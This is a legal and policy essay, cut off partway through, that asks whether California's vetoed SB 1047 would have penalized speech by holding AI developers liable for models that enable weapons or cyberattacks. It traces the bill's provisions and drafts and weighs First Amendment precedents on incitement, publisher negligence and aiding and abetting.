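# Was SB 1047's Liability for AI-Enabled Weapons and Cyberattacks a Penalty on Speech?

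## What SB 1047 would have held developers responsible for

Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill on the safety of the largest AI models. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote it. The legislature passed it in late August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later, so it never took effect and no court ruled on it. The bill would have let the state sue a company that failed to take reasonable care to prevent its model from causing a catastrophe, or from helping someone else cause one, such as a biological weapon attack or a cyberattack that disables a power grid.

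A chatbot mostly helps by producing text, such as answers to questions from a person planning violence. The First Amendment protects speech against the government, including much information that someone could put to bad use, so critics could describe SB 1047 as a penalty for providing information. One reply is that the law has long punished people who help criminals, whether with words or with tools. Another is that a model is a product, and its maker owes the public the same care as any other manufacturer. Which description fits best depends on what the bill would have held developers responsible for.

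### Who the bill covered and what they had to do

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in the enrolled version that both houses passed and sent to the governor, would have placed duties on developers of "covered models". A covered model was one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a hundred million billion billion) at a computing cost above $100 million, or one made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data) with at least 3×10^25 operations costing more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the numbers of operations, but the dollar amounts would have changed only with inflation. The bill placed no duties on ordinary users or on firms that spent less than $10 million adapting someone else's model.

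The bill also required the developer to guard against risks from a "covered model derivative", which included unmodified copies and copies combined with other software. Read literally, the clause on fine-tuned copies covered only those whose fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million, which would leave out a copy that someone had cheaply retrained to ignore its safeguards. This was probably a drafting error, since the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a plain-language guide from the bill's supporters, treats any modified version as a derivative.

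The bill required a developer, before training a model, to protect it against theft and misuse, build the means to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for catastrophic risks, including risks that would appear only after someone modified the model. The developer had to publish a redacted copy and give the state's Attorney General the full one on request. Before release, it had to assess whether the model was "reasonably capable" of causing or materially enabling a catastrophe, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put appropriate safeguards in place. After release, it had to undergo yearly outside audits, submit yearly statements of compliance, and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

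Reasonable care, the ordinary standard in negligence law, means taking the precautions that a sensible person would take in the same position. California already applied this standard. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill's March 2024 version, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), lists among existing laws a Civil Code section that makes people responsible for injuries they cause by "want of ordinary care or skill". Supporters relied heavily on this point, arguing that developers could already face negligence suits and that the bill mainly spelled out what care would look like.

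The bill also prohibited a developer from releasing a covered model, or using it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance, if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Two features of this ban matter for the speech question. It covered a company's private use of its own model, where there may be no audience. It also depended on the risk that remained, without mentioning how careful the developer had been. A court might have treated this test as equivalent to one of reasonable care, since negligence largely consists of taking unreasonable risks. But under the bill's wording, a developer could have faithfully followed a good protocol and still been in breach.

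### Critical harm: acts and information in one definition

The bill's central term was "critical harm". The California Legislature listed four kinds, and in each case a covered model or a derivative had to have "caused or materially enabled" the harm.

| Kind of harm | Scale | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | Mass casualties | Not specified |
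| Cyberattack on critical infrastructure | Mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage | Conducts the attack, or gives precise instructions for it |
| Crime by the model itself | Mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage | Acts with limited human oversight in a way that would be a crime if a human did it |
| Other grave harm to public safety and security | Comparable to the first three | Not specified |

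The cyberattack clause covers both a model that carries out an attack itself and a model that gives a human attacker "precise instructions." If a model breaks into a utility's network and switches off the pumps, few people would call the intrusion speech. Giving instructions is communication, but the developer's exposure to liability would have been the same in both cases.

The weapons clause contains no such words, but it must have covered information as well. A model could contribute to a weapon by operating laboratory software, ordering materials, or explaining things to the person doing the work, and the clause did not distinguish between these. One of the bill's exclusions shows that information counted. It removed harms enabled by information in a model's output if an ordinary person could reasonably get that information elsewhere. This exclusion would have had no purpose if a model's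 answers could never give rise to a critical harm.

The clause on crimes by a model seems the most plainly about conduct, since its typical case is a system that commits large-scale fraud or sabotage with nobody watching. But the crimes it covered included solicitation and aiding and abetting, either of which a person can commit with words alone. The clause could therefore have reached a little speech, though only where the model acted with limited supervision.

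Two further exclusions dealt with causation. One excluded harms caused by a covered model combined with other software, if the model had not materially contributed to what the other software could do. The other excluded harms that the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model had not caused or materially enabled. Nathan Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, illustrated the second with a criminal who turns a safe model into a dangerous one. If the criminal could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch, the original developer would not be liable. Calvin supported the bill as counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that co-sponsored it.

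The bill did not define "materially enable". The supporters' summary predicted that judges would often look for a "but-for" cause, asking whether the criminal would have caused the harm without the developer's activities, but the bill's text does not settle the matter. A contribution can be substantial without being indispensable, as when a model saves a capable group several months of work, or indispensable but trivial. Courts would have had to decide how much help was enough, and for a model that only answers questions, that decision would have set the limit of liability.

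### Who could sue, and for what

The bill gave the Attorney General the power to sue. It did not let victims sue under its terms, although employees harmed by a breach of its whistleblower rules could ask a court for an injunction. Victims kept whatever claims they already had, because the California Legislature stated that the bill did not limit other laws or remedies.

The Attorney General could sue over "a violation of this chapter", meaning a breach of the developer's duties. The bill contained no rule that a developer was liable whenever its model produced a certain kind of answer. If a model had helped a group make a weapon, the state would have needed to identify something the developer did or failed to do, such as skipping the tests, ignoring their results or releasing the model despite an unreasonable risk, and connect that failure to the injury. The model's answers would have been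 evidence. Supporters of the bill could fairly say that the wrong lay in the company's conduct before the harmful conversation. Critics could answer that when the danger comes from a model's answers, a duty to reduce the danger is in practice a duty to prevent those answers.

SB 1047's main civil penalty would have been up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for any later violation. For a model trained from scratch at the $100 million threshold, the maximum for a first violation would have been $10 million. The penalty would have applied only if the violation caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or amounted to an imminent risk or threat to public safety. This threshold was much lower than the one for critical harm, so a developer could have owed a penalty if neglecting its duties caused a single injury. A catastrophe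 alone, however, would not have proved that a developer had committed a violation.

Besides the penalty, the Attorney General could have sought injunctions, monetary damages, punitive damages, legal costs and "any other relief that the court deems appropriate". For punitive damages, the bill referred to California's general statute, which requires clear and convincing evidence of oppression, fraud or malice. Developers could not have used contract terms to shift their liability onto customers.

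Four considerations would have guided a court in judging reasonable care, all of them "relevant but not conclusive":

- the quality of the developer's safety and security protocol;
- how faithfully the developer had followed it;
- whether the protocol was worse than, equal to or better than those of developers of comparably powerful models;
- how rigorously the developer had investigated, documented, evaluated and managed the risks of critical harm.

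All four concern how a company runs its safety work. None refers to the content of a particular answer or depends on whether the developer wanted or knew of the harm.

### Drafts, votes and the veto

The bill changed a great deal in the seven months after Wiener introduced it in February 2024. The March version that the California Senate Judiciary Committee analyzed relied on the term "hazardous capability", meaning a model's capacity to enable a catastrophe that would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model". Before training a model, a developer had to determine whether it could reasonably exclude the possibility of such a capability, and certify that determination under penalty of perjury. A developer that could not exclude it had to adopt a long list of safeguards. A court could order the model deleted.

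By June the bill no longer included the hazardous-capability test. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the protocol now had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of "causing or enabling" a critical harm. The committee's summary of these provisions does not include the words "materially" or "precise instructions." In that summary, the cyberattack clause covered any sufficiently damaging attack on critical infrastructure that a model had caused or enabled.

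Wiener amended the bill again on 15 August, after talks with industry and academic critics. Calvin lists the main changes. "Reasonable assurance" became "reasonable care" throughout. Developers would face civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent risk. The amendments removed the penalty of perjury and a proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division. The bill no longer named deletion as a remedy, though a court may still have been able to order it under the catch-all provision on other relief.

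One of the August changes, by contrast, would have exposed developers to liability for more of what their models might tell people. An earlier exception had covered harms from publicly accessible information, and the amendment limited it to information that an ordinary person could reasonably get.

Much of the debate about the bill and free speech addressed these earlier versions, so an argument from the spring or early summer may not fit the text that passed. The complaint that developers had to vouch for their models' safety under penalty of perjury does not apply to the enrolled bill. The objection to liability for information still applies. It is, if anything, easier to make against the final text, which uses the words "precise instructions", even though that phrase narrowed the cyberattack clause.

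The Senate first passed the bill on 21 May by 32 votes to 1. Published counts of the final votes differ slightly. Maria Bustamante (2024), in *California Governor vetoes AI safety bill*, gives 48 to 16 in the Assembly on 28 August and 30 to 9 in the Senate, which had to approve the amended text. Press releases from Senator Scott Wiener's office give 49 to 15 in the Assembly and 29 to 9 in the Senate.

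Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous and that the public could get a "false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards to basic functions merely because a large system performed them. He wanted rules with a firmer empirical basis, but he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the view that California had no role in regulating AI.

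The governor did not give free speech as a reason for the veto. His message does not mention the First Amendment, and the closest it comes is praise for the state's "free-spirited cultivation of intellectual freedom", in a passage on why so many AI companies are in California. The veto is therefore not evidence that the bill was unconstitutional, or that the governor thought it was.

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a working group on frontier models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Wiener's next bill on the subject, SB 53, became law in September 2025. It relies on transparency and incident reporting and omits SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

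### The First Amendment rules in outline

The First Amendment restrains only the government, but it can apply to private lawsuits. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), an Alabama city commissioner had won a libel judgment against the newspaper, and the state's courts had held that the Constitution did not reach a private suit. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that a court uses state power when it applies a state's rule of liability to speech, whatever the form of the case. Under SB 1047, the plaintiff would have been the state's own Attorney General, so the use of state power would have been clear, and calling the penalty "civil" would not have exempted it from the Constitution.

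Some kinds of speech get little or no protection, including incitement, true threats, defamation, fraud, obscenity and speech integral to a crime. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), a state may punish a speaker for advocating crime only if the speech is directed to producing imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it. A technical answer to a stranger's question will rarely meet that test. Lawyers call speech "crime-facilitating" if it gives a listener information useful for committing a crime, whatever the speaker's purpose. The Supreme Court has never recognized this as a separate unprotected category, and in *United States v. Stevens* (2010) it refused to create new categories simply by weighing the value of speech against its social costs.

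Whether a law that burdens protected speech survives depends largely on how strictly a court examines it. Strict scrutiny applies to laws that target the content of speech. The government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and most laws fail. Intermediate scrutiny applies to laws that have some other aim and burden speech incidentally. In the standard example, *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), the Court upheld the conviction of a man who had burned his draft card in protest. The government had an important interest in keeping the draft system running, that interest was unrelated to his message, and the law restricted expression no more than necessary.

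Some laws escape both tests, even when they fall on a business that deals in speech. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Court let New York close a bookshop as a public health nuisance because of prostitution on the premises, which was unrelated to the shop's books. By contrast, courts apply a heavy presumption against prior restraints, which are orders that forbid speech before it happens. If releasing a model counts as speech, SB 1047's release ban and its provision for injunctions would both have invited challenges as prior restraints.

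Preventing mass casualties is as compelling an interest as a state can have, so a court would have focused mainly on whether the law targeted what models say and whether it burdened more speech than necessary. The definition of critical harm makes a single answer unlikely. A judge applying the phrase "precise instructions" would have to read what the model wrote and decide how useful it was, which is a common sign that a law is based on content. The judge would not need to evaluate any message to decide whether a model itself attacked a water system. Courts can also rule on how a law applies to one case without ruling on the whole law, so the bill could have been valid against a developer whose model carried out an attack but doubtful against one whose model only explained how.

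## The case that this was liability for providing information

Opponents of SB 1047 could build their free-speech objection in four steps:

1. A model that only answers questions helps to make a weapon by telling someone something.
2. The First Amendment protects true information, even dangerous information, unless it belongs to one of the few unprotected categories, such as incitement.
3. Damages and civil penalties can suppress speech as effectively as a ban, so the Constitution limits them in the same way.
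4. A state therefore cannot make a company pay for giving out information carelessly, even if a listener uses it to kill.

The argument is a serious objection when a model only answers questions, since courts have accepted most of its steps in cases about magazines, films and songs. It does not cover attacks that a model carries out itself, and several of the bill's best-known critics relied on other arguments in 2024.

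### What the opponents said

In its campaign page *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, the technology industry group Chamber of Progress called the bill an "unconstitutional prior restraint on the creation of speech", by which it meant the writing of computer code. It cited the Supreme Court's decisions in *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), which struck down limits on indecent material online, and *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), which struck down California's limits on selling violent video games to minors. Both decisions support full protection for new media, but neither settled whether writing a program is speech. The group was criticizing an early draft, but its complaint about prior restraint would still apply to the final bill's release ban.

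Will Rinehart, a senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, wrote in The Dispatch in May 2024 that much of the bill was "probably illegal under the First Amendment". He relied on two federal appeals court rulings from the 1990s dispute over exporting encryption software. In *Bernstein v. United States*, the Ninth Circuit treated a mathematician's source code as speech and struck down the export controls on it. In *Junger v. Daley*, the Sixth Circuit extended First Amendment protection to encryption programs that a law professor wanted to post online. These precedents are weaker than Rinehart's account suggests, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew its opinion to rehear *Bernstein*, and the Sixth Circuit sent *Junger* back to the trial court without deciding whether national security justified the controls. Rinehart also cited John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution, who saw a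 good but untested argument that companies have a constitutional right to train models on lawfully gathered data.

After the Assembly vote, Rinehart (2024) wrote in *California's High-Stakes AI Bill Lacks Legal Awareness* that the bill "likely runs afoul of the First Amendment" and that requiring a kill switch raised the same problem. He did not explain there what speech a shutdown mechanism would prevent.

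Chamber of Progress and Rinehart were defending a developer's right to write and publish software, which is a different and broader claim than the one about information. If restricting code restricts speech, the First Amendment would also protect a model that shuts down a power grid on its own, and a court is unlikely to go that far. The encryption cases also involved source code that programmers read to learn how a method works, but almost nobody reads the billions of numbers in a large model for that purpose.

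The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), or a16z, opened its 2 August letter to Senator Wiener with ten objections, and free speech was not among them. Its leading constitutional claim was that the bill burdened interstate commerce far more than it benefited California. It also objected that the bill covered developers with no connection to the state, that federal law already made it a crime to build biological weapons or carry out large cyberattacks, and that the text was "troublingly vague". Its warning of a "chilling effect" was about the perjury provision, which the August amendments removed, and concerned investment and research more than lawful speech. The order of objections in a lobbying letter is weak evidence of their merits. But vagueness matters for speech, because courts are stricter about vague laws when people might stay silent to avoid breaking them.

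Other critics thought of the model as a tool. From the New World's *Stop Losing on AI Liability* quotes the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who compared AI to an electric motor that could go into a blender or a guided bomb. Ng argued that if motor makers had to answer for every harmful use, they would close down or make motors too small to be useful. His argument is about who should pay for misuse of a general-purpose technology, and it fits poorly with the free-speech objection because a motor is not speech.

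Opponents could find better support in FIRE's *California and other states are rushing to regulate AI* (2024), an opinion article that the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, published after the veto. The article does not name SB 1047, but it argues that the Constitution protects a right to receive information as well as a right to speak, and that the law should treat tools for producing knowledge as "legally inseparable from the knowledge itself". The right to receive information belongs to the person asking the question, so the argument may help opponents even if a model is not a speaker. But the comparison with the printing press has limits, because printers pay taxes and follow workplace-safety rules, and FIRE itself wanted existing laws on fraud, defamation and forgery to apply to AI.

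### The video teacher and the private tutor

The most direct version of the information argument came from an online discussion. *My takes on SB-1047* (leogao, 2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, described the bill as mild and explained leogao's decision to sign a letter supporting it. On leogao's reading, a model would have to make a decisive difference to an attack, and repeating publicly available information would not count. A commenter disputed that reading of the public-information exclusion and offered a comparison.

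One commenter imagined a YouTube teacher who explains bioengineering as well as the best-known video teachers explain mathematics. Students praise the videos, and some go on to found companies, but one viewer uses what he learned to help make a weapon and kills several people. The teacher is not liable, because the country has strong norms of free speech. If an AI model gave equally good explanations and one of its students did the same thing, the commenter wrote, the model's maker could be liable under a law like SB 1047. The commenter saw no sense in honoring people who spread knowledge in one way and punishing those who spread it in another, and compared this to tolerating deaths from coal pollution while holding nuclear plants to absurd standards.

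The example overstates the bill, which would have penalized developers for breaching their own duties, not for a user's crime alone. But a narrower version of the objection still applies. SB 1047 would have required a model's developer to test whether the model would help someone make a weapon, a legal duty that a video teacher doesn't have for lessons.

Another commenter, defending the bill, replied that a model is more like a private tutor. Suppose the YouTube teacher gave individual lessons to many people, and one of them built a new biological weapon that caused enormous damage. Investigators would reasonably check whether the teacher was a co-conspirator. If records showed that the student had openly asked for help with a weapon, and that the teacher had cheerfully given it and helped plan the attack, severe punishment would be right. The commenter added that ordinary people do not currently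 watch videos and then carry out mass-casualty attacks, and may never have managed one without experts to do the difficult parts, so if such attacks began in the next few years, something important would have changed.

The tutor comparison captures a real difference between a video and a model. Every viewer sees the same video, and its maker usually knows nothing about them. A model answers one person's questions, adjusts to what that person has not understood, and may receive plain evidence of what the person intends. But the tutor in the example deserves punishment for knowingly helping, while the model's developer took no part in the conversation. The commenter left open what it would mean to punish a model. SB 1047 would have penalized the developer for its earlier carelessness, so a closer parallel is an agency that sends out tutors without checking whether they would help a murderer.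 Neither comparison settles whether free-speech law would protect that agency.

### Why instructions are not incitement

The opponents' legal case starts with *Brandenburg v. Ohio*. Ohio had convicted a Ku Klux Klan leader, who spoke of possible revenge if the government went on suppressing white people, under a law against advocating crime or violence as a means of political reform. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction in 1969 because neither the law nor the jury instructions distinguished advocacy from incitement to imminent lawless action. In *Hess v. Indiana* (1973), the Court applied the same test to an antiwar demonstrator who had shouted that the crowd would take the street later. It found that he had at worst advocated illegal action at some indefinite time, and that a tendency to lead to violence was not enough to punish him.

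Technical instructions rarely count as incitement, because making a weapon takes time and a person can explain how to make one without urging anyone to do so. The bill's opponents infer that the First Amendment protects such instructions. That follows only if they cannot lose protection in any other way.

In *Herceg v. Hustler Magazine, Inc.*, Judge Rubin (1987) doubted that the *Brandenburg* incitement test suited publications at all. He wrote that the theory grew out of concern about crowds, and quoted John Stuart Mill's example of an opinion about corn-dealers that is harmless in the press but punishable when delivered to an angry mob outside a corn-dealer's house. On this view, the test may have little bearing on instructions. Courts use other rules for a speaker who knowingly helps with a particular crime.

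### Publishers whose audiences did harm

In *Herceg*, a fourteen-year-old boy died while attempting a sexual practice he had read about in *Hustler* magazine. The article warned at least ten times that the practice was dangerous. The boy's mother and the friend who found his body sued for negligence and product liability, among other claims. The trial judge let only an incitement claim go to the jury, which awarded them a total of $182,000.

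The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed. Rubin wrote that no fair reader could take the article as advocating the practice. Under *New York Times v. Sullivan*, a state could not use damages to punish what it could not make a crime. He also refused to give speech less protection because it was not political. He argued that if a publisher could lose its protection whenever carelessly publishing a dangerous idea contributed to an injury, an article about hang-gliding could lead to liability just as easily.

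A defender of SB 1047 could also use parts of his opinion. The plaintiffs complained that the article gave unnecessary detail. Rubin accepted that the amount of detail might matter in some cases, but said this practice was so simple that anyone who understood the term roughly knew how to do it. Making a weapon that can cause mass casualties is much harder, and detail could be all that a model contributes. He also wrote that the extent of the danger was relevant, and that a state may regulate protected speech by narrow means for a compelling purpose. His remarks on negligence carry less authority than his ruling on incitement, because the plaintiffs had not appealed the dismissal of their negligence claim.

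Judge Edith Jones agreed with the result only because of that missing appeal. She thought a state should be able to make publishers pay for deaths they directly caused, and she denied that any federal court had held death to be "a legitimate price to pay for freedom of speech". A publisher could insure against such claims, she wrote, as a manufacturer insures against failing to warn its customers. But much of her reasoning depended on the low constitutional value of pornography. A clear explanation of biology has far more constitutional value, so her opinion offers only limited help to the bill's supporters.

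An earlier California case is closer to SB 1047, because the viewers injured someone else and the victim's lawyer openly argued negligence. In September 1974, NBC showed *Born Innocent*, a television film about a girl in a state-run home, which included a scene of sexual assault. Four days later, several minors who had watched and discussed the scene assaulted a nine-year-old girl in a similar way. She sued, offering to prove that NBC knew of research on child violence and should have foreseen imitation. Her lawyer told the jury that he would not try to prove incitement, only "stimulation, foreseeability, negligence, proximate cause".

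Christian (1981), writing for a unanimous California appeals court in *Olivia N. v. National Broadcasting Co.*, upheld the dismissal of the plaintiff's negligence suit. Although the plaintiff sought damages rather than a ban, Christian considered it obvious that such suits would chill speech, since networks would avoid controversial subjects for fear of liability. Christian also rejected a special rule for fiction, reasoning that the line between entertainment and instruction was too blurred and that a negligence rule could make a station liable when a child copied something from the news.

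Olivia N. v. NBC is the opponents' best precedent on negligence. Under it, foreseeable harm to a third party is not enough for damages without incitement. But the case concerned a drama broadcast nationwide, and NBC had not given any individual technical help.

The strongest statement that damages are equivalent to a ban comes from a suit over the suicide of a nineteen-year-old who had been listening to records by the rock singer Ozzy Osbourne. His family alleged that Osbourne and his record company knew that troubled young people were especially susceptible to the songs. Writing for another California appeals court, Croskey (1988) held in *McCollum v. CBS, Inc.* that the plaintiffs had to show that the music was meant to bring about imminent suicide and was likely to do so. Without such incitement, damages would be "just as violative of the First Amendment as a prior restraint". The court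 also rejected the suit on a ground independent of the First Amendment, finding that the defendants owed no duty of care because a suicide was not a reasonably foreseeable result of songs recorded years earlier.

Osbourne won similar cases elsewhere. The Los Angeles Times' *POP/ROCK* (1992) reports that the US Supreme Court refused, without comment, to reinstate two suits by the families of Georgia teenagers. The refusal left the rulings in place without endorsing their reasoning.

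Law professor Eugene Volokh and three of his students collected more decisions of this kind in a brief for FIRE and other free-speech groups. The brief appears in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Netflix Wins Lawsuit Over 13 Reasons Why, on Statute of Limitations Grounds*. Courts had refused to hold publishers liable after a video game supposedly led a fourteen-year-old to commit murder, after a rap song supposedly led a listener to kill a police officer, and after children copied stunts from television. The Ninth Circuit took a similar approach to a mushroom guide in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a product-liability case.

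*James v. Meow Media* (2002), the video game case cited in the brief, helps SB 1047's opponents less than it appears to. The Sixth Circuit objected to letting juries regulate speech through ordinary injury suits. It wanted a legislature or an agency to set a clear limit that judges could then examine. A legislature did pass SB 1047, but the bill's limit was not entirely clear because it left "materially enable" undefined.

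In the publisher cases, the plaintiffs blamed a story, a song or an example to copy for putting an idea into someone's head. Nobody in these cases had already decided on mass murder and lacked only the technical knowledge to carry it out. A court could therefore accept all of these rulings and still treat weapons instructions as a new question. An opponent can reply that the difference should not matter, because the First Amendment protects facts as well as ideas.

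Negligence law sometimes applies to true information, too. California lets patients sue a medical provider that negligently releases their records. The provider's duty arises because it holds the records in confidence, and an AI developer has no such relationship with the public. Still, the example shows that the fourth step of the opponents' argument is too broad as a general rule. The opponents need the narrower claim that a state may not punish careless disclosure of general knowledge to people who ask for it.

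### The radio contest

The leading California decision on the other side is *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975). A Los Angeles rock station, KHJ, sent a disc jockey around the area in a red car, announced where he was heading, and gave cash to the first listener who reached him. Two teenagers raced after him in separate cars, and one of them forced another motorist's car onto the center divider, where it overturned and killed him.

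The California Supreme Court upheld a jury's verdict against the station. It rejected the free-speech defense in a few sentences, writing that the Constitution does not excuse physical injury "merely because achieved by word, rather than act". The court saw the issue as whether the station should be liable for the foreseeable results of a broadcast that created an undue risk. Read broadly, the ruling would support liability for a developer whose model foreseeably gave dangerous help.

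Later judges read the decision narrowly. Christian confined it to broadcasters that urged listeners to do something inherently dangerous, and found no such urging in the NBC film. Croskey suggested that the contest was close to incitement. Rubin, who was not bound by a California court's view of the First Amendment, complained that the decision gave no guidance for distinguishing protected speech about dangerous ideas from immediately dangerous speech. He also thought that the contest, as a promotional device, might have received only limited protection. The Volokh Conspiracy post argues that the First Amendment required California's courts to limit *Weirum* in this way. However, the lower state courts could not overrule *Weirum*, which remains a decision of the state supreme court.

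Croskey distinguished Osbourne's records from the radio contest partly because there had been "no dynamic interaction with, or live importuning of, particular listeners". A chatbot does interact with a particular person, sometimes for hours, but it does not necessarily urge that person to act, and Christian treated urging as decisive. The Ninth Circuit could have said more about *Weirum* in a suit that blamed the Netflix series *13 Reasons Why* for a fifteen-year-old's suicide. It told the lawyers to be ready to discuss *Weirum* at oral argument, but then ruled that the parents had sued too late and that the siblings had no right to sue for wrongful death.

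## The case that it was like liability for aiding a crime

The broadcasters and publishers in those cases had not set out to help anyone commit a crime. The law treats people who do set out to help differently, even if they contribute only words. A bank clerk who tells a robber when the guards change shift has only passed on true information, but a jury can still convict the clerk as an accomplice. Lawyers call this aiding and abetting, which means knowingly giving substantial help to another person's wrongdoing. Many states also let victims sue the helper for damages.

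Defenders of SB 1047 could use this rule to argue that a chatbot that helps a group make a weapon does what the clerk did, so it should be no defense that the help came as text. The bill's phrase "materially enable" resembles the requirement of substantial help in aiding and abetting law. Their best precedent is a federal appeals court's decision about a book.

### The murder manual

In 1983 Paladin Press, a mail-order publisher in Colorado, released *Hit Man: A Technical Manual for Independent Contractors*, a 130-page guide to killing people for money. It sold about 13,000 copies. James Perry of Detroit ordered a copy in January 1992, along with a book on making silencers. On 3 March 1993 he murdered Mildred Horn, her eight-year-old son Trevor, and Trevor's nurse, Janice Saunders, at the Horns' home in Maryland. Mildred's former husband, Lawrence Horn, had hired him. Trevor had received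 a $2 million settlement over the injuries that left him quadriplegic, and Horn would get the money if Trevor and Mildred died. The Los Angeles Times (1998) reported that Perry received a death sentence and Horn a life sentence.

The victims' families sued Paladin for aiding and abetting the murders. Luttig (1997), writing for a unanimous Fourth Circuit panel in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc.*, matched more than a dozen of the book's instructions to things Perry had done, from how he found his client to how he got rid of the gun.

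Paladin wanted a ruling that the First Amendment barred the suit whatever the facts were, so it conceded some damaging facts for its motion only. It agreed that it had marketed the book to attract and assist criminals, that it had intended and known that criminals would use the book "upon receipt" to plan and carry out murder for hire, and that it had assisted Perry in these killings. The families conceded that Paladin also meant to sell to crime writers, police officers, criminologists and people who only fantasize about crime. Both sides agreed that Paladin had not known that Perry or Horn was planning a crime, and that its only known contact with Perry was selling him the books.

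The trial judge ruled for Paladin, reasoning that *Brandenburg* protected the book because it taught murder without inciting it. The Fourth Circuit reversed. Luttig reasoned that *Brandenburg* protects abstract teaching that violence is right or necessary but has never protected lessons in how to commit a murder. Opponents of SB 1047 make the inference the Fourth Circuit rejected, that instructions are protected because they are not incitement.

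Luttig could point to earlier cases. The Ninth Circuit had denied a First Amendment defense to a man who sold drug-making instructions by mail. Several courts had upheld the convictions of tax protesters who showed audiences how to file false returns, even when they did so at political meetings. In *United States v. Mendelsohn* (1990), the Ninth Circuit upheld the convictions of men who had distributed a computer program for recording and analyzing bets, because the program was too closely tied to illegal gambling. This case is the closest to AI, although the program's main use was bookmaking.

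Nearly all of these were criminal prosecutions, and Luttig admitted that there was "considerably less authority" on civil suits. He assumed that a state may impose civil liability for speech that it may punish as a crime, at least where its interest in preventing the conduct is "incontrovertibly compelling". Preventing mass murder clearly meets that condition, so his reasoning would also apply to the civil penalties in SB 1047. Luttig also warned of harms of this kind. If the Constitution protected Paladin, he wrote, someone could publish plans online for poisoning a city's water supply, with the admitted purpose of helping an attacker, and face no consequences.

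The Supreme Court declined to hear Paladin's appeal in 1998, and the company settled the following May, days before the trial. The Los Angeles Times' *Publisher of 'Hit Man' Manual Agrees to Settle Suit Over Triple Slaying* reports that Paladin agreed to pay the families a multimillion-dollar sum, take the book off the market and give money to two charities. Publishers Weekly's *Paladin Press Pays Millions to Settle Hit Man Case* (1999) gives a rumored figure of about $5 million and reports Paladin's complaint that its insurance company had made the decision to settle. One of Paladin's lawyers thought the insurers feared a jury so soon after the Columbine school shooting. The settlement is therefore weak evidence of whether the families would have won.

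Martin Garbus, an expert on publishing law, told Publishers Weekly that *Hit Man* contained no secrets that a reader could not find elsewhere. But Luttig's reasoning did not depend on secrecy. SB 1047 was more lenient here because it had an exclusion for public information.

### Speech that is part of a crime

Luttig relied on *Giboney v. Empire Storage & Ice Co.* (1949). A union of ice peddlers had picketed a Missouri ice company to make it stop selling to nonunion peddlers. Agreeing would have broken the state's law against restraints of trade. The Supreme Court let the state forbid the picketing. Justice Hugo Black, usually a strong defender of free speech, wrote that making a course of conduct illegal does not abridge free speech just because people carry it out partly through language. He reasoned that states could otherwise hardly enforce their laws against price-fixing and other conspiracies.

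Lawyers now call this category "speech integral to criminal conduct". According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 'speech integral to criminal conduct' exception*, the Court did not cite *Giboney* from 1991 to 2005 but has cited it repeatedly since 2006, and it now routinely lists the category among the exceptions to the First Amendment.

The exception needs a limit, because otherwise a legislature could ban any speech it disliked and call that speech integral to the crime of saying it. Volokh (2025) argues in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Eugene Volokh in Support of Neither Party* that the speech must threaten or help cause some *other* crime or civil wrong. He filed the brief in a case where a counselor who only talked with her clients challenged Colorado's ban on conversion therapy for minors, which is treatment that aims to change their sexual orientation or gender identity.

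The Supreme Court decided that case, *Chiles v. Salazar*, in March 2026 by eight votes to one and adopted a similar limit. Gorsuch (2026) asked whether the counselor's speech had a close causal connection to separately unlawful conduct, and found that it did not because her clients were free to try to change themselves.

SB 1047 would have met this requirement easily in most cases, because killing large numbers of people with a biological weapon is a crime whatever a model's answers contain. But the decision also weakens the defense that the bill mostly regulated conduct. Gorsuch held that such a law gets no lighter scrutiny for that reason, and that a court must ask whether it regulates speech in the case at hand. He wrote that the First Amendment "is no word game", in a passage reprinted in the Volokh Conspiracy's *Conversion Therapy Bans, as Applied to Talk Therapy, Regulate Speech* (2026).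 So California could not have defended a penalty over a model's written answers on the ground that the bill also covered models that break into computer networks.

### Expert advice to terrorist groups

The Supreme Court has upheld a law that punishes people for giving advice, even when the advice is peaceful. Federal law makes it a crime to "knowingly provide material support or resources" to a foreign organization that the government has designated as terrorist, and support includes training and expert advice. The Humanitarian Law Project, an American nonprofit, wanted to help two such groups, one Kurdish and one Tamil. According to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), its plans included training their members to settle disputes through international law and to petition the United Nations for relief.

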